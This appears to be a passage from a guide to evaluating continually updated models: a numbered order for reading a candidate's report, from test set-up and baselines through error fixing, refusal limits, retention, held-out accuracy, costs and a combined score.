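1. **The test set-up:** episode length, stream settings, number of questions behind each score, marking procedure, and any overlap between test questions and replayed ones.
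2. **The baselines:** scores for the frozen model and the lookup table on the same stream.
3. **Error fixing:** the rate, the number of errors made, and the number left unfixed. If the rate is very low, staff should repair the update before reading further.
4. **Strict limits:** refusals and any other tests where gains elsewhere cannot make up for a loss.
5. **Retention:** the four flip counts with a paired interval, then UKR and OKR, with original correct answers separate from later fixes.
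6. **Held-out accuracy:** the lead over the frozen model for each source, then the average weighted by current traffic.
7. **Success on arrival:** the lead over the frozen model in a sliding window, with the full CSR beside it. This comes late because a new version has no live record yet, so it describes the update method more than tonight's candidate.
8. **Costs:** computation, stored examples, and growth in the model or its memory.
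9. **The combined score, if there is one:** its formula, weights and margin of error. It can help to sort a long list of candidates, but it should not overrule a failure at an earlier step.
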